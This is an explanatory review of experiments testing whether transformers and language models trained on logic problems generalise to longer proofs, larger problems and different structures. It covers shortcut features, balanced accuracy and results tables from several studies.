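# Testing whether neural reasoners generalise to longer or structurally different problems than they were trained on

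## What these tests ask and the terms they use

A neural reasoner is a neural network trained to solve problems whose answers follow from exact rules, such as questions of logical entailment, arithmetic or search through a graph. The governing rule of a class of problems is the procedure that gives the correct answer to every problem in the class, whatever its size. For example, the governing rule of addition is the same for two-digit and two-hundred-digit numbers. During training, a network receives only examples with their answers, and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match those answers. The network may learn the governing rule, or another procedure that gives the same answers on those examples but different ones elsewhere. Researchers try to tell which it has learned by training it on one range of problem sizes and arrangements and testing it on another. Length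 generalisation means solving problems that are longer, or need more steps, than any in training. Structural generalisation means solving problems arranged differently from those in training, whether or not they are larger.

### A worked example

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on small puzzles in simple English. One puzzle describes four people. Alan is blue, rough and young; Bob is big and round; Charlie is big, blue and green; Dave is green and rough. The puzzle also gives four rules: big people are rough; anyone young and round is kind; anyone round and big is blue; rough people are green. The query is whether Bob is green.

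Forward chaining answers the question by applying every rule to the known facts, adding whatever follows, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. In the first round, it derives that Bob is rough because he is big, and blue because he is both big and round. It also derives that Charlie is rough and Alan is green. In the second round, it derives that Bob is green because he is rough. A third round adds nothing, so the procedure stops. "Bob is green" is now among the known facts, so the answer is true. The proof depth, meaning the number of successive inference steps needed to reach the answer, is two.

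The answer to whether Bob is kind is "false". Bob must be young to be kind, but no fact states that he is young and no rule can be used to infer it. "False" here means only that the facts and rules do not prove the statement, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

Backward chaining reaches the same answers by starting from the query and working back: Bob is green if he is rough, he is rough if he is big, and he is big. In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) trained networks to write out proofs about family relationships in both orders.

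A network can score well without using either procedure. When no rule contains a "not", an extra rule can add a new conclusion but never cancel an old one, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated larger puzzles of this type. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of the 80-rule puzzles from one of their generators, so a network could get that share right by always answering "true". The number of rules is a statistical feature, meaning a surface property of a problem that can be used to predict the answer without reasoning.

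An experimenter can expose such a shortcut by changing a problem's answer while barely changing its wording. If we remove "big people are rough" from the puzzle above, Bob is no longer green, though the other three rules remain. Clark and colleagues made about 20,000 deletions of this kind, each time removing a sentence that every proof of a true statement depended on. When their network had got the original puzzle right, it correctly changed its answer to "false" 81% of the time, whereas a forward-chaining program would have done so every time.

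### Distributions, scores and seeds

Most problems in this field come from a generator, a program that produces problems at random and computes their answers. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which the generator produces training problems. Test problems are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. A problem can be new to the model and still be in-distribution. Clark and colleagues made sure that no set of facts and rules appeared in both training and test data, but the same program generated both, so they shared the same statistical patterns. Any statistical feature that predicts answers in the training data will predict them about as well in an in-distribution test, so a high score on such a test is little evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

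Gontier and colleagues also distinguish unseen sizes within the training range from those beyond it. They trained networks on family puzzles with two, four and six given relationships and tested them on puzzles with two to ten. They call success on puzzles with three or five relationships interpolation, and success on puzzles with more than six extrapolation. Their networks could not extrapolate to proofs with more steps than those in training.

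Exact match is a scoring rule that counts an answer as correct only if every part of it is correct, so a sum with one wrong digit scores zero. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed can generalise differently, so experimenters commonly train several models with different seeds and report every result or an average.

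### Entailment and satisfiability

Some tests require the model to decide whether a statement follows from others, and some require it to decide whether a set of statements is consistent. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. A set of statements is satisfiable if all of them are true in at least one possible situation.

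The premises "every artist is a beekeeper" and "no beekeeper is a carpenter" entail "no artist is a carpenter". If the negation of that conclusion, "some artist is a carpenter", is added to the premises, the resulting set is unsatisfiable, meaning that its sentences cannot all be true. That artist would have to be a beekeeper by the first premise, and so could not be a carpenter by the second. In general, premises P₁, …, Pₙ entail a conclusion C exactly when the set {P₁, …, Pₙ, not-C} is unsatisfiable. Conversely, a set of sentences is unsatisfiable exactly when all of them but one entail the negation of the one left out.

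Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, test networks on satisfiability alone, relying on its equivalence to entailment. They point out that any procedure for deciding satisfiability can also recognise entailment, provided every sentence in the language can be negated. This does not guarantee that a network trained to detect inconsistency can judge conclusions, since it may have learned a shortcut that does not help with that task.

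The facts about Bob are consistent with both "Bob is kind" and "Bob is not kind", so they entail neither. A closed-world puzzle that allows only "true" and "false" as answers marks "Bob is kind" as false, the same answer it gives to statements that the facts rule out.

### What failure and success show

If a network has learned the governing rule, it will be correct on problems of every size and arrangement that it has the capacity to compute. A failure within that capacity is therefore evidence that it has not learned the rule. Success does not show that it has, because any procedure that agrees with the rule on the test problems earns the same score. For example, a network that performs forward chaining but always stops after six rounds is correct on every problem of proof depth six or less, so no number of these problems will distinguish it from a network that continues until nothing new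 follows. A single problem of depth seven might. Schlegel and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, write that test sets of this sort have "only negative predictive power".

Each new problem size or arrangement on which a network succeeds eliminates the alternative procedures that would have failed there. For example, success on a test where the number of rules no longer predicts the answer eliminates the possibility that the network is only counting rules. But without further assumptions about the network, no finite number of successes can eliminate every alternative.

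Failures can also show which procedure a network learned. Clark and colleagues trained one network only on puzzles of depth zero, where every true statement is one of the given facts. It scored 100% on new puzzles of that depth but 10.2% at depth four, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The network had learned to answer "false" to any statement that was not a given fact. This is correct at depth zero, but most of the deeper questions were about true statements.

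The argument from failure works only if the network could have computed the right answer, which is not always a safe assumption. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform before answering. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, note that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can directly solve all problems made of facts and if-then rules like those above. Deciding satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case for some richer sets of English sentences that Schlegel and colleagues used, with forms such as "every non-artist chases some beekeeper". A fixed-depth transformer therefore cannot be expected to answer such problems correctly at every size.

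Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by proving that their network was big enough. They set the weights of BERT, a widely used transformer, by hand. The first layer parses the text and each later layer carries out a round of forward chaining, so a BERT with n layers solves every problem in their class that needs at most n − 2 steps. The version they built had 100% accuracy on problems up to depth ten. Their trained networks had the same architecture and were given problems no deeper than six, so lack of capacity cannot explain why they failed on problems from a generator they had not trained on. The proof does not show whether training could ever find such weights.

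Other failures come from the format of the input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many accept only a limited number. The models that Schlegel and colleagues tested accepted at most 512, which limited the experiment to 45 sentences, or 37 when the sentences were longer. Transformers also commonly use a code for each token's position in the text. If no training text was longer than 200 tokens, the code for position 201 was never used in training, and a network may fail there for reasons unrelated to logic. An experimenter can check for this by adding irrelevant sentences to an easy problem until it is as long as the hard ones. If the network now fails on the easy problem too, its failure on the hard ones is poor evidence about whether it learned the rule.

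### Where the tests came from

The tests grew out of a dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not be a good theory of thought because thought is systematic, meaning that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a mind that builds its representations out of parts will be systematic, whereas a network could just as easily not be. They applied this to inference too, arguing that a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer P from "P and Q".

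They wrote in a footnote that it would not be very surprising to find a mind that could manage an inference with short premises but not one of the same logical type with long premises. They distinguished knowing a method from having the resources to carry it out, noting that people often understand difficult sentences better when they have more time, or pencil and paper. By this standard, failure on longer problems is weaker evidence against a network than failure on problems of the same length or shorter, at least until someone has ruled out a shortage of resources.

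Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to explain systematic behaviour as well as produce it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of only four sentences. A plain list of the four would give perfectly systematic behaviour but would not explain why every speaker has all four and never just three. Tests of generalisation measure behaviour, so even a perfect score would not provide that explanation.

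Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They trained networks to translate commands into sequences of actions, so that "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps of walking. After training on a random 80% of the 20,910 commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on the commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on those that need 24 to 48. The best average accuracy over five runs was 20.8%.

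Part of this failure came from ending the output at the wrong point. When the experimenters forced the output to have the correct length, the same network's accuracy rose to 60.2%, though it still fell from about 96% on commands requiring 24 actions to about 23% on those requiring 48. In another test, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in every combination. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% right. Length does not explain this result, since "jump twice" is short.

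Clark and colleagues reported much more favourable results in 2020. Their transformers scored 99% on new puzzles like the one about Bob, and a network trained on proofs of depth three or less scored 97.6% at depth five. They concluded that transformers can act as limited "soft theorem provers" over rules in English, but claimed only that the networks reproduced a formal reasoner's answers, leaving open whether this was reasoning. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues obtained similar in-distribution scores, but their networks did not perform as well on puzzles from other generators. They concluded that the networks had learned statistical features instead of the rule.

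The older dispute continues. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds the evidence more encouraging for large language models, but grants that small changes to an input can still alter their behaviour unexpectedly. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a training method that Lake and Baroni proposed in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The resulting model struggled with rules even slightly outside its training distribution and behaved unsystematically on many problems within that distribution.

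## Choosing which measure of size to increase

One logic problem can be larger than another because it has more sentences, mentions more things, or needs a longer proof, and these need not increase together. An experimenter who trains on small problems and tests on larger ones must choose which to increase, and the choice can decide the result. Schlegel and colleagues first increased the number of sentences, and most of their networks still performed well. When they increased the length of the proof instead, accuracy on contradictory problems fell by about 25 percentage points.

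### The problems and where they came from

Each problem is a set of English sentences, and the network must decide whether the set is satisfiable. Schlegel and colleagues wrote the problems in five fragments of English, a fragment being a short list of sentence forms with exact meanings:

- The syllogistic fragment has forms that go back to Aristotle, such as "some carpenter is not a dentist", and allows negated nouns such as "non-artist".
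- The relational fragment has no negated nouns but adds transitive verbs, as in "no beekeeper bewitches any artist".
- The extended relational fragment has both verbs and negated nouns.
- The relative-clause fragment has sentences such as "every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter".
- The negated relative-clause fragment also allows "who is not".

Solving problems in the extended relational fragment takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas a program can solve any syllogistic or relational problem using very little memory. Schlegel and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks' accuracy would follow the same order of difficulty.

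Their generator builds a syllogistic problem one sentence at a time. It chooses "every" or "no" with probability 0.8 and "some" otherwise, decides at random whether to negate each noun, and picks the two nouns from a pool. A smaller pool makes the sentences more likely to be inconsistent, because more of them share nouns. With 0.8 nouns per sentence, or 16 nouns for a 20-sentence problem, about half of the sets are satisfiable. The other fragments use different ratios, chosen to achieve the same balance.

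The correct answers come from Vampire, an automated theorem prover. Given a set of sentences translated into logic, Vampire either reports that the set is satisfiable or produces a proof that it is contradictory. Schlegel and colleagues recorded how many lines each proof had and how many of the original sentences it used. These figures are approximate because Vampire does not always find the shortest proof.

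They then took three transformers, RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra, already pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. For each fragment, they trained each network on 60,000 problems, with equal numbers of every length from 15 to 30 sentences. The test problems used different nouns and verbs, so memorising facts about artists and beekeepers would not help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three networks, with a sampling error of at most about two points.

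| Fragment | 15–30 sentences | 30–40 sentences | 40–45 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogistic | 76 | 64 | 63 |
| Relational | 93 | 89 | 86 |
| Extended relational | 74 | 72 | 71 |
| Relative-clause | 94 | 94 | – |
| Negated relative-clause | 80 | 82 | – |

The relative-clause problems stop at 37 sentences because of the networks' input limit. The networks did about as well on the extended relational fragment as on the syllogistic one, so accuracy did not follow worst-case difficulty. Only the syllogistic networks lost more than ten points on longer problems. In the relational fragment, accuracy was still 86% on problems up to three times as long as the shortest in training.

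### Why the longer problems were no harder

The contradictions hardly grew with the length of the problems, so this result is weaker evidence of length generalisation than it looks. Proving a contradiction took an average of 3.50 of their sentences in problems of 15 to 30 sentences, and 3.58 in problems of 30 to 45.

Suppose a problem of 20 sentences includes "every artist is a beekeeper", "every beekeeper is a carpenter" and "some artist is not a carpenter". These three alone make the whole set unsatisfiable. Adding 25 sentences about hunters and spies changes neither the answer nor the proof. A network that can detect only contradictions among three or four sentences would therefore do almost as well on 45 sentences as on 15.

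The relevant sentences are harder to find in the longer problems, because they are three or four out of 45 rather than out of 20. That may be why the syllogistic networks did worse. But few of the longer problems required long chains of reasoning, so neither the syllogistic networks' decline nor the other networks' success is good evidence about such chains.

### Testing by proof length

Schlegel and colleagues next used the number of lines in Vampire's proof as a measure of difficulty. This measure is rough and combines a proof's depth with its breadth, which experimenters can also vary separately. Depending on the fragment, between 29% and 86% of the randomly generated contradictions had proofs of 12 lines or fewer. To get enough long proofs, Schlegel and colleagues generated far more problems than they needed and kept those with proofs of the desired length.

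They made two kinds of training set, each combining contradictions with random satisfiable problems. In one, the contradictions had proofs of at least 6 lines, and most of these proofs were short because short proofs are more common. In the other, every proof had at least 22 lines. They tested both groups of networks on contradictions with short proofs (at most 12 lines), contradictions with long proofs (at least 42 lines) and satisfiable sets.

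| Fragment | Training proofs | Short contradictions | Long contradictions | Satisfiable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogistic | mostly short | 98 | 84 | 61 |
| | long | 68 | 100 | 57 |
| Relational | mostly short | 99 | 74 | 87 |
| | long | 61 | 94 | 89 |
| Extended relational | mostly short | 98 | 70 | 58 |
| | long | 72 | 73 | 52 |
| Relative-clause | mostly short | 99 | 70 | 90 |
| | long | 33 | 99 | 86 |
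| Negated relative-clause | mostly short | 90 | 42 | 75 |
| | long | 61 | 96 | 50 |

Networks trained mostly on short proofs were much less accurate on long contradictions than on short ones. Schlegel and colleagues give the average gap as 25 points. Two figures in their main table for the negated relative-clause fragment are XLNet's scores alone, which seems to be a mistake. Replacing them with the averages for all three networks, as the table above does, raises the average gap to about 28 points.

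Networks trained on long proofs had the opposite problem. In four of the five fragments they recognised at least 94% of long contradictions but only 33% to 68% of short ones. In the relative-clause fragment, they called two-thirds of the short contradictions satisfiable. A general procedure that can find long contradictions would also find short ones. Schlegel and colleagues compare the networks to a bad student of logic who learns the proofs instead of the principles behind them.

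Testing only on larger problems can also mislead. If Schlegel and colleagues had trained on proofs of at least 22 lines and tested only on proofs of at least 42, they would have seen near-perfect length generalisation in most fragments.

### Contradictions alone make a one-sided test

A satisfiable set has no proof of contradiction, and so no proof length. The "short" and "long" test sets therefore contain only contradictions, and a network can do well on them just by usually answering "unsatisfiable". A network that ignored the problem and gave that answer 90% of the time would score 90% on contradictions of any length and 10% on satisfiable sets, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing.

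XLNet's results in the extended relational fragment come fairly close to this. After training mostly on short proofs, it recognised 90% of long contradictions, compared with 56% for RoBERTa. But it correctly classified only 31% of satisfiable sets, compared with 72% for RoBERTa. When the two kinds of problem are averaged, RoBERTa is ahead, with 64% to XLNet's 60.5%.

The same check makes some of the highest scores look less impressive. The syllogistic networks trained on long proofs correctly classified every long contradiction, but they also classified 43% of satisfiable sets as unsatisfiable. In the negated relative-clause fragment, networks trained the same way answered "unsatisfiable" for 61% of short contradictions and 50% of satisfiable sets, so they barely distinguished the two.

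A bias towards one answer would raise a network's score on both short and long contradictions, so it does not explain the gap between them. The evidence that accuracy depended on proof length therefore stands, but the scores on contradictions do not measure how well the networks decide satisfiability.

### Building a contradiction of known size

For some fragments, an experimenter can avoid these difficulties by building the contradiction directly. In the syllogistic fragment, this involves drawing the sentences as a graph, with one point for each noun and another for its negation. "Every artist is a beekeeper" gives an arrow from *artist* to *beekeeper*, and another from *non-beekeeper* to *non-artist*. "No carpenter is a dentist" gives an arrow from *carpenter* to *non-dentist*, and another from *dentist* to *non-carpenter*.

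Write a ⇒ b if a path of arrows leads from a to b. A set of syllogistic sentences is unsatisfiable exactly when at least one of the following holds:

- it contains a sentence "some a is a b" where a ⇒ non-b, a ⇒ non-a or b ⇒ non-b;
- for some a, both a ⇒ non-a and non-a ⇒ a.

In the second case nothing could exist, since everything is either an a or a non-a, and standard logic assumes that something exists.

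For example, the sentences "every artist is a beekeeper", "every beekeeper is a carpenter", "no carpenter is a dentist" and "some artist is a dentist" cannot all be true. Three arrows lead from *artist* through *beekeeper* and *carpenter* to *non-dentist*, so no artist can be a dentist, which contradicts the last sentence. Reversing the second sentence to "every carpenter is a beekeeper" breaks the path and makes the set satisfiable, without changing the nouns or the number of sentences of each form.

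To build an unsatisfiable problem, Schlegel and colleagues made a chain of a chosen length, added random sentences to bring the problem up to the desired size, and checked that these had not created a smaller contradiction. For a satisfiable problem, they reversed one arrow in the chain and checked that the random sentences had not introduced a contradiction. The size of the smallest contradiction is then known, and the satisfiable problems closely resemble the unsatisfiable ones.

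Networks trained on random syllogistic problems averaged 65% on constructed problems with chains of two to six arrows. RoBERTa did best on chains of two and failed to generalise to longer ones. After training on random problems with long proofs, it did best on chains of five and worse on shorter and longer ones.

Training on the constructed problems gave a much better result, but only for one network, RoBERTa. After training on chains of two to six arrows, it scored 96% on a test with chains of two to ten. The test included the lengths it had trained on. But if all nine lengths were equally common, RoBERTa solved at least 91% of the problems with chains of seven to ten, even if all its errors were on those. XLNet and Electra never learned the constructed syllogistic problems.

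The 96% is evidence of length generalisation, since the contradictions themselves were longer than in training. Yet the same RoBERTa network scored only 54% on random syllogistic problems, no better than always giving the more common answer. Schlegel and colleagues point out that the constructed problems cover every kind of syllogistic contradiction, so the training data contained everything the network needed. The network may have found a cue that exists only in constructed problems, despite efforts to avoid one, which would explain both scores.

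They ran a similar experiment in the relational fragment, using a more elaborate contradiction. Its smallest version needs six sentences, such as these:

- Every artist is a beekeeper.
- Every artist is a carpenter.
- Every dentist admires every beekeeper.
- No dentist admires any carpenter.
- Some spy chases some artist.
- Some hunter chases some dentist.

The last two sentences guarantee that at least one artist and one dentist exist. The artist is both a beekeeper and a carpenter, so the dentist must both admire and not admire the same person. Longer versions replace each sentence with a chain. All three networks trained on contradictions of 6 and 12 sentences and scored 100% on a test that also included contradictions of 18 sentences.

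The same networks scored 48% on random relational problems. This failure is less surprising than the syllogistic one, because random relational problems can be contradictory in about half a dozen ways and the constructed set included only one. When RoBERTa trained on the constructed syllogistic and relational problems together, it reached 88% on random relational problems, close to the 95% it reached after training on them directly. This shows that learning from constructed problems can carry over to random ones, though Schlegel and colleagues do not explain the improvement. Perhaps a cue that works for one type of constructed problem fails on the other, leaving the network with fewer shortcuts.

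A RoBERTa trained on the extended relational fragment scored 79% on that fragment but 70% on the syllogistic fragment, where a RoBERTa trained on syllogistic problems scored 86%. A network that solves extended relational problems should do well on syllogistic ones, because about 90% of the contradictions in random extended relational problems are among sentences without verbs, which are ordinary syllogistic sentences.

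### The phase-change region

Constructing contradictions works only where logicians have a simple description of every way a set of sentences can be unsatisfiable. Schlegel and colleagues had no such description for the extended relational fragment. A more widely applicable approach is to generate problems at random but adjust the generator so that the answer cannot be predicted from the number of sentences and nouns.

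The idea comes from research on 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem consists of variables, which can be true or false, and clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A random problem with few clauses per variable is almost always satisfiable, because there are many ways to satisfy every clause, while one with many clauses per variable almost never is. The chance is about one half at around 4.2 clauses per variable. The narrow range around this point is called the phase-change region, and it becomes narrower as the number of variables grows.

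Outside the region, a network can usually get the answer from the ratio of clauses to variables, but that ratio is nearly useless inside it. 3-SAT solvers also tend to take longest on problems from this region, which suggests that these problems require more reasoning.

In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) turned random 3-SAT problems into English rules such as "if carrot and not steak then apples". They trained T5, a transformer with about 770 million parameters, on problems with 5 to 12 variables, most of them from the phase-change region. They then tested it on larger problems, both from this region ("hard") and from well outside it ("easy").

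| Variables | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 80.7 |
| 30 | 84.9 | 72.7 |
| 40 | 69.8 | 61.4 |
| 50 | 59.1 | 51.8 |

Accuracy on the hard problems fell by almost 16 points between 12 and 30 variables, but an experimenter who used only the easy problems would have found no loss over that range.

Accuracy can also fall sharply when the problems hardly grow. Richardson and Sabharwal used random 3-SAT to build harder versions of Clark and colleagues' puzzles about Bob and Alan, and kept them comparable in size to the originals. Two networks trained on the original type scored 97.5% and 98.7% on ordinary test puzzles but 57.7% and 59.6% on the harder ones, where guessing would score 50%. A standard solver could answer at least half of the original puzzles by direct inference, without trying out a value for any variable.

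Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, extended this method to fragments of English that 3-SAT cannot express. In fragments with verbs, the ratios of sentences to nouns and sentences to verbs both matter, so the phase-change region is an area on a plane instead of a range on a line. To find it, they generated random problems for many combinations of the two ratios, used the theorem prover Z3 to decide each problem, and calculated the share that was satisfiable for each combination. The region consisted of combinations where this share was between 35% and 65%. All their training and test problems came from the region, half of them satisfiable, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

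The table gives the accuracy of T5. The second column is for networks that were each trained and tested on a single fragment, with problems using up to 16 different nouns and verbs. The last two columns give the same networks' accuracy on problems with more than 16.

| What the fragment contains | Up to 16 nouns and verbs | 16 to 20 | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogistic sentences | 88.3 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
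| Relative clauses | 80.7 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| Transitive verbs | 79.5 | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| Verbs inside relative clauses | 75.1 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Pronouns, as in "who admires him" | 70.1 | 64.3 | 58.0 |

Unlike in the experiments by Schlegel and colleagues, accuracy here fell as the fragments became harder in the worst case. A second network, DeBERTa, gave similar results on problems of the trained size. Madusanka and colleagues note that worst-case difficulty cannot be the only cause, since the fragments in the third and fourth rows belong to the same complexity class. Text length does not fully explain the order either. The relative-clause problems were the longest, averaging 129 words, yet the network did better on them than on any others except the syllogistic ones.

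Accuracy also fell on larger problems in every fragment, by 13 points in the syllogistic one. Since the larger problems also came from the phase-change region, a change in the balance of answers cannot explain the drop. But Madusanka and colleagues did not report how many sentences the contradictions needed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from longer reasoning.

Sampling from the phase-change region does not guarantee long proofs. Schlegel and colleagues chose a ratio of nouns to sentences that puts their syllogistic problems roughly in the region, but many of their contradictions were still short. Madusanka and colleagues found that Z3 took significantly longer on problems from the region than on other random ones, but they accept that some were probably still trivial. Another of their results supports this. When T5 trained on all five fragments together, with as many problems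 from each as before, its accuracy on the fragment with pronouns rose from 70.1% to 82.2%. They suggest that many problems in the harder fragments depend mainly on the simpler sentences in them.

### Longer text without longer reasoning

More text can lower accuracy even when the original problem stays the same. In *Unravelling the Logic*, Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences about numbers, such as "at most 25 doctors are artists". They trained Flan-T5-XL, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, on problems from the phase-change region with 5 to 12 nouns. The model scored 89.4% on new problems of that size and 78.4% on problems with 13 to 16 nouns.

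They also took problems of the original size and added sentences that shared no nouns with them and did not change the answer. Accuracy fell to 72.1%, lower than on the problems with more nouns. The network still scored only 73.4% on padded problems that had no more sentences than the longest training problems, so the fall was not just because the text was longer than any in training. The network did have to check that the added sentences were consistent too, but that work was separate from the original problem. The problems with more nouns also contained more sentences that were irrelevant to the answer, so the 11-point fall on them cannot be attributed to harder reasoning alone.

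## Varying the depth and breadth of proofs

The networks in the previous section answered each problem directly. A network can instead write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before its final answer. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, compared the two approaches on statements with longer proofs than any in training. Traces helped on some kinds of logic problem but greatly reduced performance on the kind with the deepest proofs, where one might expect them to help most.

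### The PITA statements

The PITA dataset has over 23 million statements of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if … then". A statement counts as true if it holds no matter which of its variables are true, and as false otherwise. "If p then p" is true, but "if p then q" is false, because it fails when p is true and q is not. Each statement comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

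A search program wrote the proofs. It breaks a statement into simpler ones, tries the alternatives in a fixed order, and goes back when it reaches a dead end. To prove "if p, then q or p", it might assume p, try to prove q, fail, then go back and prove p. The written proof includes the failed attempt. If the program runs out of alternatives, the statement is false, and the record of the whole search serves as the proof.

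Tong and colleagues define depth as the number of distinct proof states in this record, where a proof state is the assumptions and goals at one point in the search. The record includes dead ends, so depth can be much greater than the number of steps in the shortest proof. Breadth is the number of distinct statements of a given size, where size counts every appearance of a variable or constant. Statements count as the same if they differ only in their variable names or in the order or grouping of the parts of an "and" or an "or". "If p then q" and "if q then p" therefore count as one statement, and "if p then p" counts as another.

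The dataset has four parts, or splits. In the examples below, → means "if … then".

| Split | Number of statements | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.6 million | (p and q) → (p or (r → false)) | true |
| Implication | 11 million | p → ((q → r) → q) | false |
| Or | 8.7 million | p → (q₁ or p or q₂) | true |
| Pigeonhole | 51,000 | (pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or 3, and pigeon 2 is in hole 3) → (they share hole 2 or hole 3) | false |

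The full split contains every statement up to size five. The implication split allows only "if … then" and goes up to size seven. Both are broad and mostly shallow. The other two splits are narrow, and the or split tests only whether p appears in a list. The pigeonhole split, the deepest of the four, is named after the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Its proofs can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes.

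### Writing a proof or answering at once

For each split, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. Trace models learned to write the whole proof and then the answer, while direct models learned to write only the answer. Both did well on new statements with proofs no longer than those in training.

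The table shows the percentage of correct answers on longer proofs for Qwen2.5-Coder models with 32 billion parameters, or 7 billion on the pigeonhole split. The figures are averages over 5 to 10 training runs, each tested on only 100 statements, so they have some sampling error.

| Split | Direct | With trace | Traces that never reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| Implication | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
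| Or | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

Traces helped on the two broad splits and hurt on the two narrow ones. Tong and colleagues report that the largest gap, on pigeonhole problems, was 50 points, but it is 47 when calculated from the averages here. Models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed the same pattern.

To check whether trace models did better on the broad splits just because they had learned from proofs, the experimenters took models already trained to write proofs and made two copies of each. They trained one copy to answer directly and the other to keep writing proofs, with about the same amount of additional training text. On the implication split, median accuracy was 30% for the copies that answered directly and 57% for those that wrote proofs. Having learned from proofs was therefore not enough to match the models that still wrote them.

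In 2020, Gontier and colleagues found that much smaller networks generalised better on plainly worded family puzzles when they answered directly than when they wrote a proof first. The proof-writing networks rarely produced valid proofs of lengths absent from training. When given the correct proof, they outperformed the direct-answer networks on puzzles within the training range, which suggests that their own faulty proofs had led them to wrong answers.

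The PITA results do not show that depth caused the reversal. Depth here measures the work of one search program, which a direct model need not do. In the or split, the program can spend many steps taking a long list apart, but a transformer can compare p with every item in parallel. The pigeonhole split has a different weakness, because its 51,000 statements come from only 36 arrangements of pigeons and holes, each written with every possible placement of brackets. Moving the brackets can change the search without changing the answer. If versions of one arrangement fall on both sides of the median proof length, a direct model could match a test statement to an arrangement from training and give the same answer.

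Deeper proofs also tend to come with longer texts. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, separated the effects of depth and text length. They gave released language models facts and if-then rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and asked whether a given statement could be proved. In their main test, each problem contained only material relevant to its proof, so depth and text length had a correlation of 0.97. A first statistical analysis attributed nearly all the loss of accuracy to text length, but the correlation was too high to distinguish the two effects reliably.

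They then kept the text at about 2,600 tokens and asked about statements at different depths within it. The average accuracy of four models fell from 85.5% at depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, to 68.3% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99.1% at depth 0 in the main test, where those problems had about 133 tokens. Longer text therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points even without inference, and increasing the depth to 10 at the same length lowered it by another 17.

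### When the balance of answers changes with length

In PITA's implication split, 99% of the training statements are true, but only 14% of the longer test statements are. One likely reason is that the search program can stop once it proves a statement true, but must try every alternative before labelling one false.

This changes what a score means. Tong and colleagues define chance as the accuracy of guessing "true" as often as it was correct in training. If a share a of the training statements and a share b of the test statements are true, chance is

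ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

This comes to about 15% for the implication split and 58% for the pigeonhole split. The direct models' 34.8% on implications is therefore above chance in this sense, though well below half. But a model that always answered "false", without any reasoning, would score 86% on the implication test and 87% on the pigeonhole test, more than either kind of model achieved.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It is the average of a model's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones, so any constant answer scores 50%. Tong and colleagues could calculate it only approximately for trace models, because their saved results did not show which of the unanswered statements were true. Suppose that a model left U statements unanswered and that u of these were true. Write R₁ and W₁ for the numbers of true statements it got right and wrong, and R₀ and W₀ for the same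 numbers among false statements. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ [ R₁ / (R₁ + W₁ + u) + R₀ / (R₀ + W₀ + U − u) ].

Trying every u from 0 to U gives a lowest and a highest possible value.

| Split | True in training (%) | True in test (%) | Direct, balanced | With trace, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 35.6 | 33.6 | 79.7 | 87.9–88.9 |
| Implication | 99.0 | 14.3 | 59.1 | 66.6–69.6 |
| Or | 64.6 | 38.7 | 100.0 | 96.2–97.1 |
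| Pigeonhole | 39.6 | 13.2 | 90.5 | 33.8–59.4 |

The reversal remains under balanced accuracy, but the benefit of traces on the implication split shrinks from 42 points to about 10 at most. The direct models had recognised 91% of the true statements there and only 27% of the false ones, as one might expect when nearly every training answer was "true". Since most of the test statements were false, this bias lowered the models' ordinary accuracy far more than their balanced accuracy.

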